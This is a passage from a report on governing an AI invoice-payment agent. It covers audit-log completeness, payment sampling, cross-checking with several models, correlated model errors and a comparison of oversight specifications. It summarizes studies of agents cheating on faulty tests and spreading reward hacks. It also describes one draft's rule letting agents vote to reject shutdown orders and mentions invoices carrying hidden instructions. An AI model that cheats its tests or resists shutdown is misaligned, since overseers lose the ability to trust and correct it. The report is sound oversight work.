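The draft also has a circular step. Each agent's identifier is the fingerprint of its identity document, and the log entry that registers the agent must contain that identifier. But the document must contain a receipt for the same log entry before anyone calculates the fingerprint, so a developer who followed both rules literally could never register an agent. Hood's draft was due to expire on 27 November 2026. Buyers should also ignore its statement that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires cryptographic proof of where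 records came from.

A2A-CaseVerify addresses how to check the evidence when the other companies' systems are no longer available. The companies save a bundle of events, the links between them and a fingerprint of the whole case. A program then compares the bundle with a profile, which lists the required events and their order. In the paper's example, a doctor starts a case, an agent orders a test, a laboratory agent returns the result, and an insurance agent receives the claim.

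The profile can catch omissions that a hash chain can't. When Alshammari and Bahsi left out the laboratory result before calculating the fingerprints, every fingerprint was correct, but the program rejected the case because a required event was missing. For the €48,000 invoice, the profile could require an order, a delivery, an invoice, an approval and a payment, each linked to the one before.

The program accepted the one valid healthcare case and rejected all 13 altered versions. The researchers designed the alterations to trigger existing checks, so the result shows that the code works as intended, not how often it would catch real fraud. The result also depends on the companies having captured the events honestly and on the final fingerprint and the profile being trustworthy. Nothing ties the profile's version to the case. If someone removed the delivery requirement from the profile,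 a rejected invoice could pass with no change to the evidence, so the companies should record the profile's version next to the fingerprint.

### When to accept that a log is complete

"Our logs are complete" is not yet a claim that anyone can check. Zhao requires it to specify:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it and who writes them, all of which the auditor must be able to obtain
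- the rule for reaching a verdict

Zhao supports the claim only if the evidence rules out an unrecorded violation. The usual way to do this is to compare the log with an independent record that every relevant action must reach, checking each for entries missing from the other. If a payment appears in the bank's records but not in the log, the log is incomplete, and if the bank has no record of a logged payment, the log may be false.

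Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can't be enough, for the same reason that a record without the payee's account can't be. If the agent breaks the rules by making an extra payment and doesn't record it, its log is identical to the log for a month without that payment. Signatures, hash chains and outside fingerprints don't help, because they would be identical too.

A single violation is enough to contradict the claim. But if the violation is something missing, such as an approval, the auditor also needs to know that the approval log is complete. Otherwise the company may have obtained the approval and lost the record. The verdict is then "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate finding.

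These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the independent record may miss some of the agent's actions. For example, a statement for one bank account doesn't cover a company credit card. Zhao also assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them, which is too generous. Dai and colleagues showed that it is easy to make an agent's software record something that never happened, so checking log entries against the bank statement matters as well.

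In one of Zhao's examples, a signed log shows three emails, but the mail server shows four. The fourth came from the agent's account, but a person might have used the same account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it. The invoice company can avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent its own login at the bank.

### Auditing a sample of payments

An auditor could check the invoice agent's approvals like this:

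1. **Write down the claim before looking at any records.** For example: "From 2 to 27 November 2026, the agent made no payment of €5,000 or more, or to an account not on file, unless a person had first approved that amount and account under version 12 of the payment rules."
2. **Get each record from whoever wrote it.** The bank supplies the statements for every account and card the agent could use. The payment system's administrators supply the approvals and the history of the supplier file. The outside party supplies the lodged fingerprints. None of this should pass through the team that runs the agent.
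3. **Check that the log is intact.** Recalculate the chain, verify the signatures, look for missing sequence numbers, and compare the fingerprints and record counts with the lodged ones.
4. **Match every payment, not just a sample.** Software can compare about 8,000 bank payments from the 20 working days with the log, using each entry once. It can also find every payment that needed approval and check that one exists for the same amount and account, with an earlier time.
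5. **Choose the sample from the bank's records.** An auditor who picks payments from the log can never pick one that the log leaves out. About 600 payments should have needed approval. Take 60 at random, then add all the unmatched ones.
6. **Check what software can't.** For each payment in the sample, compare the approver's screen with the account that received the money. Then check the approver's written reasons against the phone and warehouse records.
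7. **Give a verdict on each payment and then on the claim.** For anything undecidable, name the record that would have settled it.

If all 60 payments are in order, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of approvals have the faults covered by step 6. A fault in the sample can contradict the claim that a person properly checked every payment, but only a check of all 600 could support it.

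Suppose the bank shows 8,000 payments from the agent's login and the log has 7,998. One of the missing payments has a valid approval for the same amount and account, so the log is incomplete, but the agent followed the approval rule for that payment. The other is for €7,200 and has no approval, although the approval records for that month are complete. That payment contradicts the claim that the agent followed the rule, even if the other 7,999 were correct. If the company had lost the approval records for that afternoon, the auditor would have to report that the €7,200 payment could not be checked, and report the lost records as a separate failure.

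## Whether to require more than one model provider

The invoice agent runs on one company's model. If that company has an outage, the agent can't pay anyone, and if the model tends to misread a certain kind of invoice, it will probably keep doing so until someone notices. A buyer or regulator might respond by requiring a second model provider, which could mean any of three things:

| Requirement | What the second provider does | Main benefit | How to test it |
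|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to switch | Nothing, until the company decides to move | Less dependence on one provider's prices and decisions | Run a batch of old invoices on the other model |
| Standby | Takes over during an outage | Less downtime | Cut off the main provider and see whether work continues |
| Cross-checking | Reviews the payments that the main model proposes | Fewer bad payments | Submit bad invoices and count how many get past both models |

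Using a second provider as a standby reduces downtime, while using it to cross-check the first increases downtime. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated. With a standby, the agent stops only when both are down, which is 0.01% of the time. With cross-checking, every payment needs both models, so the agent stops when either is down, which is 1.99% of the time. A contract that only requires "at least two model providers" would allow either arrangement.

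A company that wants both benefits needs a third provider, or staff who can do the checking during an outage. It should also ask where the models run, because two model companies may rent computers from the same cloud provider, so one fault could stop both.

### What the specifications require

BIAN describes AGP as "model- and framework-agnostic" because AGP's rules apply between the company's tools and the AGP server. A company can therefore change models without rewriting those rules. AGP doesn't require a second provider, and it can't ensure that a replacement model will handle invoices as well as the old one.

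AIGA comes closer to requiring several models, but only for reviewing updates. In Aylward's design, an agent's proposed change to itself goes to a council of five "diverse, sandboxed AIs". If at least three rate the change low-risk, it goes ahead automatically. If any rates it high-risk, or they disagree, it goes to a human board, where a set number of members (such as three of five) must sign.

These rules conflict if three AIs rate an update low-risk and two rate it high-risk, since one rule approves the update and the other escalates it. The safer reading is that approval must be unanimous. Aylward doesn't define "diverse", so five models from one company might qualify. And because the council reviews only changes to the agent, it would never review the €48,000 payment.

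AIGA's "multi-vendor" rule requires agents in the two highest risk tiers to run in at least two different kinds of protected hardware, such as a secure area of the main processor and a separate security chip. Each confirms which software is running, so an attacker would have to defeat both to hide a second process. The rule doesn't protect against a model's mistakes, because the same model can run on both kinds of hardware.

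Some safeguards make it harder to change providers. Under AIGA, replacing an agent's core model requires human review and a new certification. Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, a practitioner's submission to the Financial Stability Board, proposes tying an agent's permission to act to a fingerprint of its exact model and settings, so that any change cancels the permission. Both rules would stop someone from slipping in an untested model, but they would also keep a standby model from taking over in an outage unless the company had got it approved in advance.

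None of AGP, AIGA or the EU AI Act requires models from different companies. Article 15 of the Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but a backup could be a manual process or another model from the same provider. A vendor who claims that a law or standard requires several providers should be able to cite the clause.

### Shared mistakes across companies

Cross-checking is much less useful if both models miss the same bad payments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

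Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate pairs of models also shared more errors, even when the two came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. When models judged other models' answers, they gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own, again after controlling for accuracy. A checking model might likewise be too lenient with an agent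 that resembles it, even if a different company made the agent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found similar overlap among coding agents running newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and each was tested on a million inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, largely because many agents had made the same geometry mistake. When both versions in a pair had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same coding tool and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools.

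Taking the majority answer of three versions still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million in the study by Ron and colleagues. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) evaluated such votes across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Five-version votes achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model.

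Using a different model may matter more than using a different provider. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors small models made in rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Errors from models in the same family were not measurably more correlated than errors from other pairs of models.

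Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. AIGA's council of five would be worth about two if its members were as correlated as these nine. Agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because when all nine models agreed in Kohli's main test, they were wrong 9% of the time.

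The best single model roughly matched or beat the majority vote in all three of Kohli's sentence tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result, with 84.3% accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it.

In a majority vote, weak models can outvote a strong one. The invoice company can avoid this by holding a payment whenever either checker flags it. A second checker then can't cause the company to miss more fraud, but it can add false alarms.

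None of these studies tested payments, and several used multiple-choice questions or older models, so they don't show how often two current models would miss the same forged invoice. But they give good reason not to assume that two companies' models fail independently.

### Whether bad behaviour spreads between models

Agents can also copy bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. After seeing one teammate's cheat marked as accepted, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

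Vaid reports no live teams that combined models from different companies. The first 14 experiments all used one OpenAI model, and the later ones tested other models separately. The study therefore can't show whether adding Claude to a team would have made the other agents behave better.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, did mix models from different companies. They trained small open models to cheat on coding tests, then showed the resulting code to other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 52% of its submissions after seeing three examples and in 85% after seeing ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in under 1%, although in some later tests it cheated on up to 30% of the tasks it had first failed. Anthropic's model did much worse than OpenAI's in this study but much better in Vaid's, so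 a buyer can't tell from a company's name which model will resist.

These experiments have two lessons for cross-checking:

- **Don't show the checker the first model's verdict.** Most of the checking models in Hu and colleagues' study let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed its tests. The invoice checker should see the invoice, the order and the supplier file, but not the agent's reasons for paying.
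- **Keep refused requests away from other agents.** In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running the same model as the agents approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated too, although the record nearly always labelled it as rejected.

The reviewer's result also shows that a check by the same model can work well, at least when the fault is easy to recognise.

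### Two checkers for the invoice agent

Suppose the company uses two models to check payments, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If *p* is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two models' misses, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both models miss 0.1² = 1% of bad payments. If ρ is 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.4%, so when one model misses a bad payment, there is a 64% chance that the other misses it too.

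The 60% in Kim and colleagues' study is the share of jointly wrong answers that matched, so it is not a value for ρ, which describes how often two models go wrong on the same item. Kohli's figures are values for ρ, and they ranged from 0.16 for the least similar pair of models to 0.60 for the most similar. If the same correlations held for invoices, the company's pair of models would miss between 2.4% and 6.4% of bad payments, depending on which two it chose.

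Suppose each checker also wrongly flags 5% of good payments. The table counts false alarms as if all 400 daily payments were good and false alarms were as correlated as misses.

| Arrangement | Bad payments missed | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 20 |
| Either checker can hold a payment, independent errors | 1% | 39 |
| Either checker can hold a payment, correlation of 0.6 | 6.4% | 28 |
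| Both must object, independent errors | 19% | 1 |
| Both must object, correlation of 0.6 | 13.6% | 12 |

Independent checkers catch more fraud, but they also produce more false alarms, because they rarely flag the same good payment. Approvers already review 30 payments a day, which would include about three of the 39 false alarms. The other 36 would raise their workload to 66 reviews a day.

At a correlation of 0.6, the second checker catches an extra 3.6 of every 100 bad payments and adds about eight false alarms a day. If the company received 27 fraudulent invoices a year and had no other way to catch them, the second checker would stop about one more fraud a year. At six minutes each, reviewing the extra false alarms would take about 190 hours a year. That time could be worth spending to stop a €48,000 fraud, but not a €500 one.

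### Arguments for and against a mandate

A rule requiring two providers is easy to check, since an auditor only has to read the contracts and confirm that both models are in use. It also reduces a company's dependence on one supplier, which might raise its prices, withdraw a model or change its terms. For work that can't wait, such as answering emergency calls, a standby model from another provider could prevent serious harm during an outage.

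The strongest reason to require more than one provider is that nobody can test for a fault they haven't thought of. If a fraudster discovers wording that stops one model from flagging a changed account number, another provider's model may still flag it. A company that has only tested for known tricks wouldn't know it needed the second model.

However, the same wording might fool both models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) notes that attacks designed for one model often work on others with a similar structure. Different companies also train on much of the same public text, and sometimes build on the same underlying model, so a mandate can't provide more variety than the market offers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examined 38 models from 20 providers and found little diversity to exploit. Choosing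 groups of five models for how differently they produced their answers reduced wrong majority answers from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100 questions.

A mandate also has direct costs:

- **Data exposure.** With cross-checking, about 100,000 invoices a year would go to a second company, many of them with bank details. A breach at either company could expose them.
- **Security and testing.** The company has another set of passwords and connections to protect. It also has to run its checkpoint tests on both models.
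- **Inconsistent behaviour.** A standby may hold an invoice that the main model would have paid. If it takes over halfway through a payment run, it also has to know which payments the main model has already requested, or it may request them again.
- **Barriers for small firms.** Much of the set-up work is the same for 20 invoices a day as for 400. At six minutes each, a person could check all 20 in two hours, and a rule that counts only AI providers would give the firm no credit for that.

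Small firms might respond by buying a product that bundles two models. They would then depend on the company that sells the bundle, which is the kind of dependence the mandate was supposed to reduce.

### Requiring a test instead

The alternative is to require evidence that the second check catches what the first one misses. Ghanem argues that vendor names are weak evidence of independence and proposes measuring it for each pair of model and checker. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the model's own mistakes divided by its miss rate on mistakes from other sources. If the checker misses 20% of the invoice agent's mistakes but 10% of those that staff planted, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. Ghanem recommends measuring again after every model update because a new version can change the result.

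Ghanem also describes how an older software engineering standard, IEEE 1012, fails in this situation. It defines an independent reviewer as one with separate technical work, management and funding, but two organisations could meet all these conditions and still use the same model.

A contract should limit the share of bad payments that every checker misses, because requiring independence alone doesn't keep that share low. Two independent checkers that each miss half of all bad payments would both miss 25% of them, while two that each miss 2% would both miss only 2%, even if their mistakes were identical.

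The company could test this fairly easily by running 300 bad invoices through both checkers in one batch, since a long run or an unusually high share of fakes doesn't affect software the way it affects human reviewers. If no more than three got past both, the company could say with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate was below about 2.6%. A pair with a true rate of 6.4% would miss about 19 and clearly fail.

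However, the result depends on which invoices are used. A vendor that chose the test cases could pick easy ones, so the company or an independent assessor should prepare them and keep them secret. The batch should include the kinds of fake used to test approvers, invoices with hidden instructions, and bills for work the supplier never did.

The second check can be ordinary software, which Ghanem prefers wherever it can do the job because it doesn't share a model's blind spots. But a program that compares account numbers can't tell whether a consultant worked the 40 hours on the bill, so a second model is most useful for questions like that. No checker will help if the company's own rule is wrong, for example if it lets staff add an account without calling the supplier.

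### The precedent in financial rules

Financial regulators already deal with firms that rely heavily on one outside supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm buys technology services for a critical or important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers. It also needs a sufficiently tested exit plan for these functions.

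DORA allows a firm to adopt a multi-supplier strategy but does not require one. It is a good model for the first two requirements, switching and standby, because it focuses on whether the firm could continue its work without the supplier and limits the strictest duties to the most important functions. A rule for AI agents could take the same approach and require a standby only where an interruption would cause serious harm.

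The precedent is less helpful for cross-checking. An exit plan can show that a bank could move to another model within a month, but not whether both models would approve the same forged invoice. A regulator worried about shared mistakes would also have to ask for test results.

### What to require for the invoice agent

Suppliers can usually wait a day for payment, so the company doesn't need a standby. It should be able to switch providers, and it should add a second model only if tests show a benefit:

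1. **Switching.** The company shall be able to move the agent to another provider's model within 20 working days. Once a year, it shall test this by running 400 old invoices and all the checkpoint tests on that model, with a test bank account.
2. **Outages.** If the model is unavailable, the agent shall make no payments. Staff shall pay urgent invoices by hand, under the same approval rules.
3. **Ordinary checks.** Before any model reviews a payment, software shall compare the account with the supplier file, the amount with the order, and the invoice number with those already paid.
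4. **Second model.** The company shall add a checking model only if it and the main model together miss no more than three of 300 bad invoices that the ordinary checks can't catch. The checking model must also catch some that the main model misses, and add no more than ten false alarms a day. The company shall repeat the test whenever either model changes.

The fourth rule doesn't specify who makes the checking model. If another model from the same provider passes the test and one from a different provider fails, the company should use the one that passed.

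## How the specifications compare in formality and scope

The invoice company could write all its requirements into a contract, but suppliers will usually refer to published documents instead. Some of these documents are precise but have no authority, and others have legal force but do not specify the details.

### What makes a document formal

A reader can judge how formal a document is by checking for seven features:

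- **Legal force:** a law obliges people to follow it.
- **Mandatory wording:** it marks some statements as requirements, usually with MUST or SHALL.
- **Data formats:** it defines the fields of a message or record, so that different programs can read them.
- **States:** it defines the stages a request can be in and which changes between them are allowed.
- **Conformance tests:** it comes with tests that a product can pass or fail.
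- **Working implementation:** someone has built software that follows it.
- **Endorsement:** a legislature, public authority or recognised standards body has approved it.

Legal force and endorsement give a document official standing, while the other five make it precise. A document can have one without the other. HEM has mandatory wording, message formats and a list of permitted state changes, but it is the work of one author at a company called MyAuberge. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is law, but it defines no states or formats. Zhao explains that a MUST in an Internet-Draft applies to products that implement the draft and creates no legal duty.

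A draft's stated status can make it look more official than it is. HEM's May version and the March version of the Agent Audit Trail both list "Standards Track" as their intended status, but this is only the status their authors hope for. The IETF's page for the March Agent Audit Trail lists no publication stream and no intended status. HEM's May version also gives two expiry dates, 19 and 29 November 2026. Buyers should therefore check a draft's status on the IETF's website rather than rely on the document.

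### Nine documents compared

Most of these documents have come up already. The new one is AIUC-1, a private certification standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

| Document | Author and standing | Version and status | Binding force | Checkpoints | Audit trail | Model providers | Proof of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | Amended July 2026; high-risk duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | Law | Human oversight of high-risk systems; two-person check of biometric matches | Automatic logs for high-risk systems | Several not required | Conformity assessment |
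| Singapore's framework | IMDA, a public authority | Version 1.5, updated June 2026 | Voluntary | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | Monitoring; nobody can delete failure records | Several not required | None prescribed |
| AIMS | IETF working group | Draft 00, September 2026; lapses March 2027 unless renewed | None | Approval must be tied to a verifiable permission | Seven minimum items; tamper-evident | Model not a minimum item | Deployer sets the criteria |
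| HEM | Sato, individual draft | September 2026; lapses March 2027 unless renewed | None | Five states, ten triggers, six decisions | Log of requests and decisions | Not addressed | Product's behaviour |
| Agent Audit Trail | Sharif, individual draft | August 2026; lapses February 2027 unless renewed | None | Escalation recorded before the action | 12 required fields; hash chain | Optional field for the model | Procedure for checking the chain |
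| AIGA | Aylward, individual draft | January 2026; expired 30 July | None | Five risk tiers; some requests go to people | Signed hash chain | Five "diverse" AIs review updates | Certificate from a proposed authority |
| AGP | BIAN, an industry network | Version 0.9, stable draft | By contract | Blocks actions that lack authority or a required approval | Hash-chained ledger | Works with any model | More than 200 tests |
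| Microsoft's specifications | Microsoft | Control: 0.3.1 beta; audit: 1.0 draft (both June 2026) | By contract | Checks at eight points; can escalate to a person | Five required fields; hash chain | Works across agent frameworks | Control: tests that compare software versions |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a private company | July 2026 release; updated quarterly | By contract | Human approval optional | Logging required | Checks on model vendors | Certificate |

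AIMS has slightly more standing than the other Internet-Drafts because a working group has adopted it. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

AIGA is the weakest document to cite. It has expired, and it depends on regional authorities to certify agents and on internet providers to cut off those that break the rules. It also lists limited liability as a benefit of certification, but only a legislature or court can grant that.

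Even a current Internet-Draft is an awkward basis for a contract, because every draft carries a warning that it is inappropriate to cite it other than as "work in progress". A buyer who wants to use one should attach the exact version and take individual requirements from it, without calling it a standard.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. According to Fortune (2025), it aims to provide insurance, audits and certification for companies that use AI agents. The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

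AIUC (2026), in its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, and Schellman, the first audit firm it accredited, describe the process:

1. AIUC helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and software.
2. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks.
3. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC examines the vendor's evidence.
4. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

An audit follows every year, with technical tests at least every three months. The tests cover malicious instructions and other attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks defined by the customer, invented facts, and tool calls. The tool tests, which matter most for the invoice agent, check whether it can take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its role. Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that auditors review the code, configuration and logs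 of the live product.

AIUC-1 is less demanding about human oversight. Vendors are expected to check tool calls before they run and to cap transactions, but they "may" choose whether to add human approval for sensitive actions. Letting users pause or stop the agent is also optional, although failure plans may include a way to freeze the system. An agent could therefore be certified without any human checkpoints.

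Tamper-evident logs may also be optional. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a copy of the logging requirement from April 2026, marks logging as mandatory but tamper evidence as supplemental.

Zeltser, a security executive, is more concerned about who runs the scheme. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and the vendor chooses which one to hire. Zeltser thinks the closest precedent is the credit rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

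AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This gives AIUC an incentive to test properly, but only for agents it insures and losses its policies cover. If a vendor has the certificate but no insurance, AIUC mainly risks its reputation.

AIUC is open about its commercial interest. It also advises financial firms that a provider's certificate alone does not show that an agent is properly configured in their own environment. For example, a provider might have certified its invoice agent with a payment cap that the firm later removed.

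### Where the documents agree

The specifications' most useful point of agreement is that control belongs outside the model. AGP, AIGA, HEM and Microsoft's control specification all rely on separate software to hold or block an action, and IMDA also favours system-level controls. Microsoft also argues against relying on prompts, because the model reads its instructions in the same stream as text an attacker may have written.

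The documents also agree that agents should leave records, and most of the technical ones call for those records to be tamper-evident. They often use different names for the same step. AGP's "require approval", Microsoft's "escalate" and AIGA's "defer to human" all send a decision to a person. A company that switches products may therefore be able to keep its payment rules and change only the names.

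### Where they conflict

HEM lets an approver end a session, and the agent can't opt out. Under AIGA, agents in the two highest risk tiers can vote on a shutdown order from the central authority if they consider it abnormal. If more than 75% reject it, the agents ignore the order, enter a restricted mode and alert a human board.

Aylward's example is an order to shut down a hospital, and guarding against a hacked authority makes sense. But the vote also lets faulty agents reject a legitimate order. The agent's operator has a separate emergency stop that the vote doesn't cover, so AIGA may still be compatible with Article 14. A company that used both HEM and AIGA would have to specify which orders the agents could reject.

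Sharif's March version calculates each hash in the chain from the whole previous record and allows only one way of preparing the text. Microsoft uses nine selected fields and a different method. AIGA requires different hash functions from both. Software written for one type of chain would reject a valid log of another type, so a company is better off choosing one method.

AIGA can require high-risk agents to report their reasoning, and claims that secure hardware proves the report is honest. AIUC recommends relying on records of the agent's actions instead. This is safer because secure hardware can't show that an explanation is true.

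If the log fails, a product can't comply with both Microsoft's audit specification and Sharif. One section of Microsoft's specification requires the product to carry on, while Sharif requires it to hold an escalated action until the software has recorded it.

### What none of them requires

None of the nine documents requires a company to measure how many bad requests its approvers miss. Singapore's framework comes closest by recommending regular audits of human oversight. AIUC-1 requires the agent to be tested every three months, but a vendor can pass those tests without anyone checking whether approvers notice problems such as a changed account number.

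The record formats have a similar gap, since they make the approver's identity optional or omit it. Microsoft forbids anyone checking a log from marking it non-conforming because the approver is missing. A log could therefore meet the specification without showing who approved any of the payments.

Zhao proposes that future guidance require companies to name a second record-keeper for each type of important action. For the invoice agent, this could be the bank. Zhao also notes that NIST's draft on AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to later work. The draft therefore has no set place for a company to describe its approval step.

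None of the documents includes a test for whether models from different providers make the same mistakes, so a company that relies on two models to check each other has to write its own.

### Detailed rules or broad duties

An assessor can test compliance with detailed rules. If a format requires 12 fields, for example, a program can count them in every record. Suppliers also know what to build, and buyers can compare products. Small companies benefit in particular, because they can follow a list without paying a lawyer to interpret words such as "appropriate".

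But detailed rules go out of date quickly. The Agent Audit Trail had 11 required and 10 optional fields in March 2026, and 12 required and 15 optional fields by August. HEM went from five triggers to ten between May and September.

The same control number can refer to different requirements in different releases. In the April copy of AIUC-1, E015.3 was about protecting logs from tampering, but in the July release it covers log storage. If a contract required "E015.3" without a date, the supplier could argue that secure storage was enough.

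Broad duties stay applicable longer than detailed ones. EU lawmakers adopted Article 12 in 2024 without mentioning agents, but its logging duty covers high-risk agents and will probably cover whatever replaces them. The duty is also broad enough to let a hospital and a recruitment company log different things.

The drawback is that, until a regulator or court rules on the question, a company can do very little and still claim to comply, for instance by showing its overseers a ten-minute video about automation bias.

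Detailed rules do not prevent token compliance. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society requirements. Similarly, an approval button can meet a technical specification even if the approver routinely clicks it without reading the requests.

One solution is to combine a broad legal duty with a technical standard that experts update. The table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft European standard on logging, includes requirements for identifying which events to log and for continually reassessing that choice. This could stay useful longer than a fixed list of events. According to Zhao, the draft was still awaiting approval in late September, and ISO/IEC 24970, a separate international standard, had reached its final draft.

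Contracts usually work better when they specify the result. A clause such as "No payment of €5,000 or more shall leave the company's bank account unless an approver has accepted that amount and that payee" will still make sense if the company changes its agent or approval software. Technical detail is still necessary where two programs must exchange data, because they can't check each other's records unless they use the same format.

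### Who benefits from adoption

Many of the people who write or explain these documents would profit from their success. Sharif works for CyberSecAI, and Sato works for MyAuberge. HEM is the entry point to Sato's set of four drafts, so a company that adopts it may come to depend on the other three. Microsoft's control specification has a free licence, but it connects directly to Microsoft's own agent framework and will form part of the company's governance toolkit.

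A small but growing number of companies also sell services and products related to AIUC-1. Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits, calls it the most technically grounded certification for agents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promises "credible, independent evidence" from a process in which BSI sells a service. BSI is also the UK's national standards body, but selling an AIUC-1 audit does not make AIUC-1 a British standard. Credo AI, which sells governance software, announced in September 2026 that it was adding AIUC-1 to its product.

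The documents can still be right despite these interests. People who build agents often understand the problems best, and few others will spend months writing a specification. But a buyer should look for evidence from someone who gains nothing from a sale, and be especially careful with claims about what the law requires. Sato describes HEM as the technical specification for the oversight that Article 14 requires, and BIAN calls AGP "EU AI Act ready". Neither the Act nor the Commission has given either specification that status.

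A company's endorsement of a specification doesn't show that the company's own product works. Microsoft's announcement includes an endorsement from CrewAI, whose software failed to carry out half of the approved actions in one set of tests.

### Combining documents for the invoice agent

The company doesn't need all nine documents. It can start with the rules it has no choice about and work down to the technical details:

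1. **Law.** Add to the written decision on the agent's status under the EU AI Act a list of the laws that do apply, such as rules on accounting controls and data protection.
2. **Guidance.** Use Singapore's framework to check whether the company has overlooked any actions that might need approval. Don't make the whole framework a contract requirement, because much of it is advice that an assessor can't test.
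3. **The company's own requirements.** Put its own specification for payments and approvals into the contract. HEM is a useful checklist for finding gaps in it, even if no product follows HEM.
4. **Approval software.** Choose one product to enforce those requirements. AGP is a good starting point because it blocks actions by default and has a test suite. Microsoft's control specification may suit a company that uses several agent frameworks.
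5. **Permissions.** Take from AIMS the rule that ties each approval to a permission that another system can verify.
6. **Record format.** Choose one format and one type of hash chain. If the company uses the August version of the Agent Audit Trail, it should make the approver and model fields mandatory and add the policy version and payee's account.
7. **Proof.** Require the supplier to pass the company's own payment tests. An AIUC-1 certificate can add evidence about attacks that the company lacks the skills to simulate.

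AIGA is not on this list because its version has expired and it requires authorities that the company can't create. The company can still use individual ideas from it, such as requiring human review before anyone replaces the agent's model.

The contract should name the exact version of each document and the person who decides when to move to a newer one. It should also state which requirements take priority when they conflict: "The law shall prevail over the company's requirements, and the company's requirements shall prevail over any specification cited in this contract." Without this clause, a supplier that uses Microsoft's audit specification could argue that it was right to keep paying invoices while the log was down.

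### Judging a supplier's claim

If a supplier advertises an invoice agent as "AIUC-1 certified and EU AI Act compliant, with human approval and tamper-proof logs", a buyer needs to ask a different question about each claim.

Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit for certification. The buyer should ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and compare them with what it is buying. It should also request the latest quarterly test results and ask whether the audit covered human approval, stop controls and log protection.

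**Which duties under the EU AI Act does the supplier mean?** An agent that only pays invoices is not high-risk, so Articles 12 (logging) and 14 (human oversight) don't apply to it. The claim could therefore be true even if the supplier has built neither. A useful answer would list the articles that apply and explain why.

The supplier should state which payments need approval, whether a customer can make the approval automatic, and whether an approval covers the exact amount and account. If the supplier cites a specification, the buyer should ask which optional parts the supplier has implemented.

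When a supplier promises "tamper-proof" logs, Zhao advises buyers to find out which records could prove the supplier wrong by asking who writes each record, whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it, and which record the agent doesn't write.

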